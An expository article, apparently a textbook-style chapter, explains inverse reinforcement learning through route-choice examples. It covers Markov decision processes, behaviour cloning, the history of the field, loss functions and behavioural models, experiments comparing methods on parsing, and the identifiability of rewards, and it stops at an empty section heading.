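# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Inferring Reward Functions from Human Demonstrations

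## What inverse reinforcement learning is and what it starts from

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives numerical rewards for its actions, set by a reward function, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL works in the opposite direction, starting from behaviour, usually a person's, and looking for a reward function that would explain it.

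Route choice is an everyday example. Suppose a driver can get to work by a motorway, which takes 25 minutes and costs 3 euros in tolls, or by a back road, which takes 35 minutes and costs nothing. If she takes the motorway because she prefers it, then saving ten minutes is worth at least 3 euros to her, or 30 cents a minute. One trip gives only this lower bound, but a thousand trips with different tolls and delays narrow the figure down. If the record also shows hills or scenery, an analyst can estimate their value too. Engineers have done this with 110 million trips from Google Maps, learning a reward function with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the largest published application they know of.

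One could also try to write the driver's preferences down by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give +1 for an action that reduces the difference in speed between the merging car and the traffic, and −1 for one that increases it. A car could still earn this reward while cutting in dangerously close to other cars, so the designer adds terms for the gaps and then has to balance the weights of all the terms. Recordings of real drivers on entry ramps already reflect those trade-offs, and IRL is a way to infer them.

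### The decision process

Most IRL methods model the demonstrator's situation (the demonstrator is the person whose behaviour was recorded) as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has five parts, $(S, A, p, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, such as the junction where the driver is now. $A$ is the set of actions, such as the exits she can take. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, regardless of what happened earlier. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

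A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and keeps to the policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

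The action value fixes the first move as well. It is the expected total for taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

Under the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right].$$

In words, the value of a junction is the reward for the best exit plus the discounted value of wherever that exit leads. A computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess at $V^*$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so there is exactly one solution, and an optimal policy picks an action that attains the maximum in each state. Rawat and Rust note that a pass takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ arithmetic operations. Many IRL methods have to solve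 the problem again for every reward function they try, so computing time matters much more than in ordinary planning.

Two further quantities summarise a whole policy. The occupancy measure is the discounted expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

Added up over all states and actions, it comes to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Feature expectations are coarser. The analyst chooses a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as minutes spent and tolls paid, and takes their expected discounted totals:

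$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, \phi(s,a).$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, then the expected value of a policy from its starting states is $\theta^\top \mu(\pi)$. The commuter's trip is short, so we can ignore discounting and use total minutes and euros as the features. The motorway takes 25 minutes and costs 3 euros, while the back road takes 35 minutes and is free. With weights of −0.4 per minute and −1 per euro, the motorway scores −13 and the back road −14, so she takes the motorway. If the weight on time is −0.2 per minute instead, she takes the back road. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every reward of this form, even if they follow different routes.

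### What is given and what is sought

An IRL problem has two inputs. One is an MDP with the reward left out: the states, the actions, the discount factor and, in the classical version, the transition probabilities. The other is a set of $N$ demonstrated trajectories or, more rarely, the demonstrator's complete policy. The output is a reward function $\hat r$ that, in the wording of Arora and Doshi, "best explains" the behaviour. It may take the form of a few feature weights, a neural network or a probability distribution over candidate rewards. From the trajectories the analyst can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging,

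$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t^{i}, a_t^{i}),$$

where $i$ numbers the trajectories.

Arora and Doshi's definition assumes that every trajectory is perfectly observed, and most of the methods they survey assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* defines the problem more loosely. Its data are measurements of behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", along with the agent's sensory inputs where these are needed and a model of the environment where one is available. The sensory inputs can matter because a driver who could not see the traffic jam ahead did not choose to drive into it. Even perfect data do not determine a unique reward function, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal.

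### Copying the actions instead

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to use the same recordings. It treats each recorded state as an input and the recorded action as the correct answer, and fits a policy by supervised learning, typically by maximising $\sum \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the data. It needs no reward and no model of the environment, and Rawat and Rust point out that it doesn't need to assume the demonstrator acted optimally. Few methods are more convenient when there are plenty of recordings and the learner will meet the same situations as the demonstrator.

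*Inverse RL*, a set of online study notes, attributes the failures of cloned policies to a mismatch of states. Supervised learning assumes that the states come from the demonstrator's distribution, but once the cloned policy is in control, its own mistakes determine which states it meets. For example, if a cloned driver drifts a little closer to the kerb than the demonstrator ever drove, the data contain no example of how to steer back, and the next action is likely to be worse.

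Suppose the clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is on the demonstrator's path, and never recovers after its first error. The expected number of steps off the path in a task of $T$ steps is then at most $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, a bound that grows with the square of $T$. With an error rate of 1%, the clone spends about half a step off the path in a 10-step task and about 37 steps off it in a 100-step task. If it could recover at once from each error, it would spend only 1 step off the path in the 100-step task. Never recovering is the worst case, and many real tasks allow some recovery (a car that misses a turning can usually take the next one). One remedy, called DAgger, runs the learner, collects the states it reaches, and asks the demonstrator what to do in them, so it requires a demonstrator who is still available.

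In IRL, by contrast, a learner with a reward function and a model of the environment can plan from any state, including states that no demonstrator visited, so it can find a way back from the kerb. This requires extra computation for planning, and it relies on the inferred reward being roughly right in places where there were no data.

### Why a reward and not a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the "most succinct and transferable definition of the task", according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024). Ng and Russell (2000) took this idea from reinforcement learning, and the wider case for inferring rewards rests on it.

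In the road example, a reward is more succinct than a policy. A policy for a town with 1,000 junctions has to list an exit for every pair of junction and destination, a million entries in total, while a reward over minutes, tolls and hills has three weights. The reward is this short only if someone has found features that capture what drivers care about. The Google Maps reward has 360 million parameters, so it is not compact in any ordinary sense.

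Transfer is the more important claim. If the council closes a bridge, the transition probabilities change, and every policy entry that sent drivers over the bridge is useless. Drivers presumably still feel the same way about minutes and tolls, so one can solve the Bellman equation again with the old reward and the new map. Arora and Doshi, who credit the point to Russell, go further, arguing that even slight changes, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, are likely to make a learned policy unusable. That seems too strong as a general claim, because plenty of policies tolerate some noise. Their other example is better. When the learner's world contains states that the demonstrator's did not, a reward may only need extending to cover them, while a policy may have to be discarded. All of this assumes that the inferred reward describes the driver's preferences and does not also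 encode facts about the old road network.

### Where the problem came from

Control engineers asked the inverse question first. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took a linear controller as given and asked whether it minimised some quadratic cost function. This became the field of inverse optimal control. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a set of notes on learning for robots, uses this older name throughout, and the reference entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists it as a synonym for inverse reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi separate the two, reserving inverse optimal control for methods whose target is the mapping from states to actions.

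Economists developed the same idea independently. John Rust's 1987 study of bus engine replacement, subtitled *An Empirical Model of Harold Zurcher*, used the decisions of Zurcher, a maintenance manager, to infer how he weighed the cost of a new engine against the rising cost of running an old one. A model of strictly optimal choice cannot explain why two people choose differently in the same observed state. Rawat and Rust explain that economists solve this problem by adding to each action's reward a random term that the decision maker sees and the economist does not. Machine learning researchers later reached the same formulas using entropy. Economists call this work structural estimation because it tries to recover the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour. They call a model that only summarises behaviour a reduced-form model, and Rawat and Rust liken the difference to the one between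 IRL and behavioural cloning.

In machine learning, Russell (1998) raised the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* and included models of human and animal behaviour among its uses. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gave the first algorithms for choosing among them. They named two purposes for IRL: teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Much of the later disagreement about how well IRL works comes from conflating these two quite different purposes.

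### Three aims, three standards of success

Someone who wants to imitate the demonstrator needs a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's, and the inferred reward can be wrong as long as it leads to such a policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. In a well-known success, a remote-controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from a reward over 24 features, inferred from an expert pilot's flights. Counting how often the learner's actions match the demonstrator's is a poor measure of success, because a single wrong action at a critical moment can ruin the task while barely changing the count. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare the values of the two policies under the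 true reward, which is possible only in tests where the experimenter knows that reward.

A reward used to predict behaviour in a changed environment should be tested on behaviour after the change, because it can fit the original data perfectly and still predict wrongly. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data hardly show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol leaves most citizens better off, raises more revenue and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. A method that only reproduced purchases under the old tax could not have made this forecast.

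The most ambitious aim is to learn what a person wants, so as to act on her behalf. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes this as IRL in its most general form, a way of learning human preferences from raw observations of behaviour. Even perfect prediction of her behaviour is not enough for this aim, because people make mistakes. A driver might always avoid the ring road because she wrongly believes that it is slow. A system built to imitate her should avoid it too. A system built to predict her behaviour should expect her to keep avoiding it until, say, a sign shows her the real travel times. A navigation system that serves her interests should send her down the ring road. Her recorded trips are the same in all three cases, and an IRL method that assumes she knows the true travel times will conclude that she dislikes ring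 roads. To tell a dislike from a false belief, the analyst has to add an assumption about how she gets from what she wants to what she does, because the trips do not contain that information.

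## The loss function and the assumed policy class

To infer a driver's preferences from her trips, an analyst needs a behavioural model, a rule that predicts a policy from any reward function. He also needs a loss function, a formula that measures the mismatch between the predicted policy and her recorded trips. He can then try a reward, predict how a driver with that reward would behave, calculate the loss, and adjust the reward to reduce it. Different behavioural models and loss functions can lead to very different rewards from the same trips, and recording more trips does not remove the differences.

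### Two nested problems

Let $r_\theta$ be a reward function with parameters $\theta$, let $M$ be the MDP without its reward, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the demonstrations. Most IRL methods then solve a problem of the form

$$\min_\theta \; L(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{D}) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\theta = B(r_\theta, M).$$

Here $B$ is the behavioural model and $L$ is the loss. The regulariser $\Omega(\theta)$ is a penalty that favours some parameters over others regardless of the data, such as the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Neu and Szepesvári set up one new method in this way in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first presented in 2007). In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), they argued that the other IRL algorithms of the time have the same form,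 although their inventors had started from quite different principles.

The policy class is the set of policies $\pi_\theta$ obtained by varying $\theta$. If a driver's behaviour lies outside this class, no reward reproduces it exactly, and the loss determines which policy in the class counts as the best fit.

An algorithm for this problem usually has two loops. The inner loop computes the policy for the current reward, and the outer loop changes the reward to lower the loss. The inner loop takes most of the computation. With $\gamma = 0.95$, cutting the largest error a thousandfold can take 135 passes over the Bellman equation, so a run with 100 outer steps can take 13,500 passes. Neu and Szepesvári suggested running the two loops in parallel, because a small change in the reward is likely to change the solution only slightly.

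Researchers in operations research study the same problem under the name of inverse optimisation. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, separate methods that demand a perfect fit from methods that tolerate errors. A perfect fit means that the demonstrated policy has to be exactly optimal. If the demonstrator always takes action $\hat\pi(s)$ in state $s$, there must be values $V$ such that, in every state,

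$$V(s) = r(s,\hat\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\hat\pi(s))\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Many rewards meet these conditions, including the reward that is zero everywhere, so the choice among them depends entirely on the regulariser, which typically favours the reward closest to a prior guess. This approach suits design problems, such as a council setting tolls to make certain routes the best ones for drivers. Recorded human behaviour rarely meets the conditions exactly, because people are inconsistent and measurements are noisy, so the analyst usually needs a loss that measures how badly the record violates them.

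### Three behavioural models

The simplest behavioural model is optimal choice. Let $Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ be the action value of $a$ when the agent acts optimally afterwards. Then

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad a \in \arg\max_b Q^*_\theta(s,b).$$

If several actions tie for the maximum, the analyst has to add a rule for choosing among them, such as picking each with equal probability.

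A second model allows for mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. It applies the softmax function to the ordinary action values:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*_\theta(s,a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\beta Q^*_\theta(s,b)\right)}.$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If the motorway is worth 1 more than the back road, a driver with $\beta = 1$ takes it on 73% of her trips and a driver with $\beta = 5$ on 99%. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity her choices approach optimal. Oddly, although she chooses imperfectly now, $Q^*_\theta$ is calculated as if she will choose perfectly at every later junction.

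The third model removes the oddity by replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with a log-sum-exp. The result is a pair of equations known as the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_\theta(s'), \qquad V_\theta(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_\theta(s,a).$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \exp\left(Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)\right)$. It doesn't need a separate inverse temperature $\beta$, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect. Value iteration can solve the soft Bellman equations for $Q_\theta$ and $V_\theta$, just as it solves the ordinary Bellman equations.

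Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that economists using Rust's method reached the same model. If the random terms that economists add to the rewards follow a type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax, and the expected value of the best option is the log-sum-exp, up to a constant.

The two softmax models can disagree even when every route is equally good. Suppose a driver first chooses between a bridge and a tunnel. One road leads on from the bridge and two lead on from the tunnel, and all three routes have a total reward of zero. Without discounting, the ordinary action values of bridge and tunnel are both 0, so the second model assigns half of the trips to the bridge and a quarter to each tunnel route. In the third model, the second road raises the tunnel's value to $\log 2$,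 about 0.69, and each route gets a third of the trips. The third model thus treats equal routes equally, which seems attractive, but a third looks too low for the bridge if the two tunnel roads are really two lanes of the same road.

Analysts can also change the planning equation. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, start from the finding that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They build this into the equation for the action values and estimate the demonstrator's attitudes to loss and risk from her choices. They keep the same softmax rule and likelihood loss, which shows that analysts can change the planning equation without changing either.

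### What a loss can compare

A loss can compare the predicted and demonstrated behaviour at several levels of detail.

| What the loss compares | A typical loss | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Squared difference between $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ and the demonstrated frequency, or $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ | How much a wrong action costs |
| Values | Value of the best policy minus value of the demonstrator's, both under $r_\theta$ | Different behaviour of equal value |
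| Feature expectations | $\lVert \mu(\pi_\theta) - \hat\mu \rVert$ | Different routes with the same feature totals |
| Occupancy measures | A divergence between $\rho_{\pi_\theta}$ and the demonstrator's occupancy measure | Actions in states that neither policy visits |
| Trajectory probabilities | $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log P_\theta(\tau_i)$ | How the remaining probability is spread over unrecorded routes |

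Two policies that agree in every state have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same feature expectations, but policies with the same feature expectations can choose different actions. For example, if two roads both take 25 minutes and cost 3 euros, a loss on minutes and euros is the same for either road, while a loss on actions differs between them.

Comparing trajectories often comes to the same thing as comparing actions. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of its transitions, and the transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$. Maximising the likelihood of whole trajectories is then the same as maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions, as Sanghvi and colleagues point out. Ratliff and Mazumdar rewrite this loss in another useful way. Let $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ be the share of visits to $s$ on which the demonstrator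 took action $a$, and $w(s)$ the share of all recorded decisions that she made in $s$. With $n$ recorded decisions,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) = \sum_s w(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\right) + \text{constant}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$ is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Minimizing the likelihood loss therefore moves the predicted action frequencies towards the demonstrated ones, giving the most weight to the states the demonstrator visited most.

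Computing time also affects the choice of loss function. Chan and colleagues explain that for linear decision problems, minimising the value that the recorded decisions give up is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. Minimising the distance between recorded and optimal decisions is much harder, and for general convex problems it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. However, under certain conditions and with enough data, minimising the distance gives estimates that fit as well as any parameters could, which is not guaranteed for losses based on value.

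### One record, several rewards

Suppose a traveller makes the same trip ten times and takes the fast road eight times. The fast road has reward $\theta$ and the slow road has reward 0. There are no later decisions, so the value of each road is its reward.

The first case is optimal choice, with the squared policy error as the loss. For any positive $\theta$, whether 0.01 or 1,000, the model predicts that she always takes the fast road, and the error is $(1 - 0.8)^2 + (0 - 0.2)^2 = 0.08$. For any negative $\theta$, the error is 1.28. The ten trips therefore determine only the sign of $\theta$. An algorithm that follows the slope of the loss cannot make progress, because the loss is flat on both sides of a jump at zero. Chan and colleagues describe the same difficulty in linear programmes, where a tiny rotation of the cost vector can move the best solution from one corner of the permitted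 region to another.

The analyst might instead require the 80/20 policy to be exactly optimal. An optimal traveller mixes two roads only if they are equally good, so $\theta$ must be 0. This reward would fit any other record just as well, so it can't be used to predict the traveller's choices.

A loss on values does have a slope, but it ends up in the same place. If $\theta$ is positive, the traveller gives up $\theta$ on each of her two slow trips, an average of $0.2\theta$ per trip. If $\theta$ is negative, she gives up $0.8|\theta|$ per trip. The smallest loss is at $\theta = 0$. Margin methods get around this by requiring the chosen road to beat the other by a fixed amount. With a margin of 1, the average hinge loss is

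$$0.8\max(0,\,1-\theta) + 0.2\max(0,\,1+\theta),$$

which falls until $\theta = 1$ and rises after that. The answer is now 1. It would also be 1 if she had taken the fast road on six trips or on nine, so its size comes from the margin and only its sign comes from the traveller.

With softmax choice and $\beta = 1$, the probability of the fast road is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The likelihood is highest when this probability is 0.8, which gives $\theta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The squared policy error gives the same answer here because the softmax class contains a policy that fits the record perfectly. With $\beta = 2$ the answer would be 0.69, since her choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and $\theta$. If she had taken the fast road on all ten trips, the likelihood would keep rising with $\theta$, and only the regulariser would keep the estimate finite. Adding a penalty of $0.05\theta^2$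 to the average loss would give $\theta \approx 1.63$, and $0.01\theta^2$ would give 2.82.

The loss and the policy class together determine the inferred reward. The answers for the 80/20 split would all be the same if she had taken the fast road on 8,000 of 10,000 trips, and they lead to different forecasts. Suppose rewards are in euros and the council introduces a 1-euro toll on the fast road. A traveller who chooses optimally abandons the fast road if $\theta = 0$ and is indifferent between the roads if $\theta = 1$. With $\theta = \ln 4$ and softmax choice, she still takes the fast road on 60% of her trips. An analyst also can't safely carry a reward from one model to another, since $\theta = 1$ in the softmax formula predicts 73% fast trips before the toll, while the record shows 80%.

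### Matching the demonstrated policy

Policy matching, the method that Neu and Szepesvári introduced in 2007, combines the loss of behaviour cloning with a policy class that comes from planning. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} w(s)\left[\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\right]^2,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the softmax policy over ordinary action values. Unlike a cloned policy, this one can plan in states that the demonstrator avoided, although the loss itself only checks the states in the record.

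To lower the loss, the algorithm needs to know how each action probability changes with each reward weight. For weight $k$ this is

$$\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta_k} = \beta\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\left[\Phi_k(s,a) - \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\,\Phi_k(s,b)\right],$$

where $\Phi_k(s,a)$ is the derivative of $Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ with respect to $\theta_k$. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\Phi_k(s,a)$ is simply the expected discounted total of feature $k$ after taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies an equation much like Bellman's,

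$$\Phi_k(s,a) = \phi_k(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_b \pi^*(b \mid s')\,\Phi_k(s',b),$$

with $\pi^*$ an optimal policy for the current reward. Suppose a driver takes the coast road more often than the model predicts, and that the coast road offers more scenery than her average option. Raising the weight on scenery makes the coast road more likely, so the update raises it.

Fitting $\theta$ is harder than ordinary curve fitting, partly because the map from rewards to policies is not smooth. $Q^*_\theta$ contains a maximum, which creates kinks. If the choice between the fast and slow roads lies one step ahead, getting there is worth $\gamma\max(0,\theta)$, which is flat for negative $\theta$, rises for positive $\theta$ and has no derivative at zero. Neu and Szepesvári proved that such kinks are rare. If changing $\theta$ by one unit changes no reward by more than $R$, it changes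 no action value by more than $R/(1-\gamma)$, and a function whose rate of change is bounded in this way has a derivative almost everywhere. The soft Bellman equations have no such kinks, because they replace $\max(0,\theta)$ with the smooth function $\log(1 + e^\theta)$.

The map also sends many different parameters to the same policy. In a continuing task, for example, adding 5 to every reward doesn't change which actions are better. Ordinary gradient steps also depend on arbitrary units. If the analyst measures a feature in hours instead of minutes, a step with the same step size has 1/3,600 of the effect on the reward. To address this, Neu and Szepesvári use the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy. Their algorithm multiplies the ordinary gradient by the generalised inverse of $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of all the action probabilities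 with respect to $\theta$.

They tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid in which moves succeed 70% of the time, using ten demonstrations of 100 steps each and a reward with five features. When they replaced the features with random linear combinations of them, the average policy error was zero to four decimal places with natural gradients and 0.0702 with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm. When they added random noise to the features, the errors were 0.0163 and 0.2473 respectively. With the original features, plain gradients had the lowest error, 0.0011. The results are good evidence that natural gradients work well with badly scaled features. The comparison with the max-margin algorithm is less fair, because policy matching is designed to minimise the error used as the score, while the max-margin algorithm is designed to perform well under the demonstrator's reward.

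The likelihood loss is another way to match a policy. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) compares it with the squared error, using the same softmax policy for both. In the two-road example, both losses lead to $\ln 4$. But if the search starts at $\theta = -5$, where the model's policy is nearly deterministic but wrong, the slope of the likelihood loss is about 0.79 in size and that of the squared error only about 0.02. An algorithm using the squared error can therefore take a long time to move away from such a starting point.

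Their hardest test was a sailing problem in which the boat has to reach its goal as quickly as possible in changing winds. The learner received 5,120 demonstrated trips. The likelihood method matched the expert's average reward of −11.76. Policy matching averaged −1,630, even though it picked the expert's action in 90.9% of states, compared with 93.9% for the likelihood method. Most of the lost reward came from a few wrong moves straight into the wind, which carry a penalty of 100,000. The methods performed much more alike on two grid problems. Montesano helped develop the likelihood method, so an independent replication would be useful.

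In the sailing test, Ratia and colleagues also computed the derivatives faster by treating the optimal policy as fixed under a small change in the reward, which reduces the calculation of $\Phi_k$ to a matrix inversion. The running time of the likelihood method fell from 332 to 53 seconds, with no loss of reward.

### Comparing losses on a single task

Neu and Szepesvári made a broader comparison by applying IRL to parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. A parser can build a tree representing this structure step by step. Each state is a partly built tree, each action applies a grammar rule to an unfinished phrase, and the reward is that rule's score. The best parse is the tree with the highest total reward. The demonstrators are the people who annotated the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* sentences with their correct trees, and IRL has to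 find rule scores that lead to the same trees.

Neu and Szepesvári used sentences of up to 15 words and a deliberately simple grammar with 3,392 scores to learn. Every method used the same features and data and made 100 passes through the training set. The experiments took about 30,000 hours of processor time. The baseline was a standard parser that sets each rule's score from how often the annotators used that rule. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. The table gives the results with regularisation, first on a single test set and then averaged over ten splits of the data (cross-validation).

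| Method | What it compares | F1 on one test set (%) | F1 in cross-validation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy matching | Actions | 88.58 | 88.46 |
| Max-margin planning | Values, with a margin | 88.11 | 87.91 |
| Maximum entropy | Trajectory probabilities | 87.69 | 88.16 |
| Multiplicative weights | Values | 87.02 | 86.09 |
| Perceptron | Values | 86.73 | 87.25 |
| Baseline | Rule frequencies | 84.47 | 86.12 |

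On the single test set, policy matching reduced the baseline's error by 26.46% and maximum entropy reduced it by 20.73%, a gap of 0.89 points of F1. In cross-validation the gap was only 0.30 points and was not statistically significant. Without regularisation the order changed, with max-margin planning at 88.45%, maximum entropy at 88.28% and policy matching at 88.26%. Neu and Szepesvári concluded that these three methods were significantly better than the perceptron and multiplicative weights, but that the data did not show which of the three was best.

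Details of the optimisation mattered about as much as the choice among those three losses. Across four step-size rules, without regularisation, policy matching's test-set F1 ranged from 86.82% to 88.03%, while maximum entropy's ranged only from 86.82% to 87.27%. Maximum entropy was at a disadvantage because its loss needs a sum over all possible trees, which Neu and Szepesvári approximated with the 50 highest-scoring ones. It was also the slowest method, taking 13 hours for 100 passes. Max-margin planning took about 8 hours, and policy matching roughly 10% longer.

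Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which compares feature expectations, did worst, scoring 76.81% without regularisation, well below the baseline. The original algorithm ends by mixing several policies to match the demonstrator's feature expectations. Neu and Szepesvári left this step out because they wanted a parser that always returns the same tree for the same sentence. We can therefore infer little about the full algorithm from this score.

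Parsing is an unusually easy setting for IRL because the effect of every action is known exactly and the annotators' trees count as correct by definition, so a method can succeed just by reproducing them. Nobody knows the true rule scores, if there are any, and two methods with equal F1 may have learned quite different scores.

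## How the environment limits which reward can be identified

Suppose an analyst records a driver for so long that he knows her policy exactly, including the probability that she takes each exit at each junction. He also knows the road network, and her choices follow his behavioural model. He still can't work out her reward function, because many reward functions lead to the same policy. The transition probabilities determine which reward functions these are, so a reward inferred on one road network can fit her behaviour there perfectly but predict it wrongly on another.

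### Different rewards, same behaviour

The zero reward fits any optimal driver, and so does her true reward multiplied by any positive number. Another change, potential shaping, is less obvious. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and define

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

Along a trajectory, all the added terms cancel except $-h(s_0)$. The driver gains $\gamma h(s_1)$ when she enters state $s_1$ and loses the same discounted amount when she leaves. The remaining term depends only on where she starts, so it changes every policy's value by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best. The action values become $Q(s,a) - h(s)$. Both softmax models from the previous section depend only on differences between action values in the same state, so their policies don't change either.

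Softmax choice removes most of the other ambiguities. If a softmax driver takes the motorway on 70% of her trips, the back road on 20% and the ring road on 10%, we can infer that the back road is her second choice. We couldn't infer this from the trips of an optimal driver who always takes the motorway.

| Change to the reward | Optimal choice | Softmax choice with known $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set every reward to zero | Fits any policy | Fits one rather random policy |
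| Multiply by a positive number | Same policy | More or less consistent choices |
| Make the worst action worse | Same policy | She takes it less often |
| Potential shaping | Same policy | Same policy |

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any two rewards that fit the same softmax policy rank all policies in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same. If the demonstrator is assumed to act optimally, this holds only in environments with a single state and two actions. In every other environment, there are two rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

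### Counting the unknowns

A network of 100 junctions with four exits each has 400 state-action pairs, and a reward function assigns a number to each. A policy has only 300 free values, because the four probabilities at each junction must sum to 1. In general, a policy has $|S|(|A|-1)$ free values and a reward has $|S||A|$, which leaves $|S|$ numbers undetermined.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly what those numbers are. For a policy that follows the soft Bellman equations, choose any function $v$ of the state. Then

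$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

is the only reward that produces the policy $\pi$ and has $v$ as its value function. The record determines the first term and leaves $v$ completely open. Moving from one $v$ to another is potential shaping, so shaping accounts for all of the remaining ambiguity. The difficulty is that an action value adds together what the driver gets now and what she expects later, and her choices reveal only differences between the sums.

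The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards that fit the demonstrated behaviour under a given behavioural model. For a softmax policy, the formula above generates the whole set. For optimal choice, the set contains every reward that satisfies the Bellman inequalities in the previous section.

### Swapping the destinations

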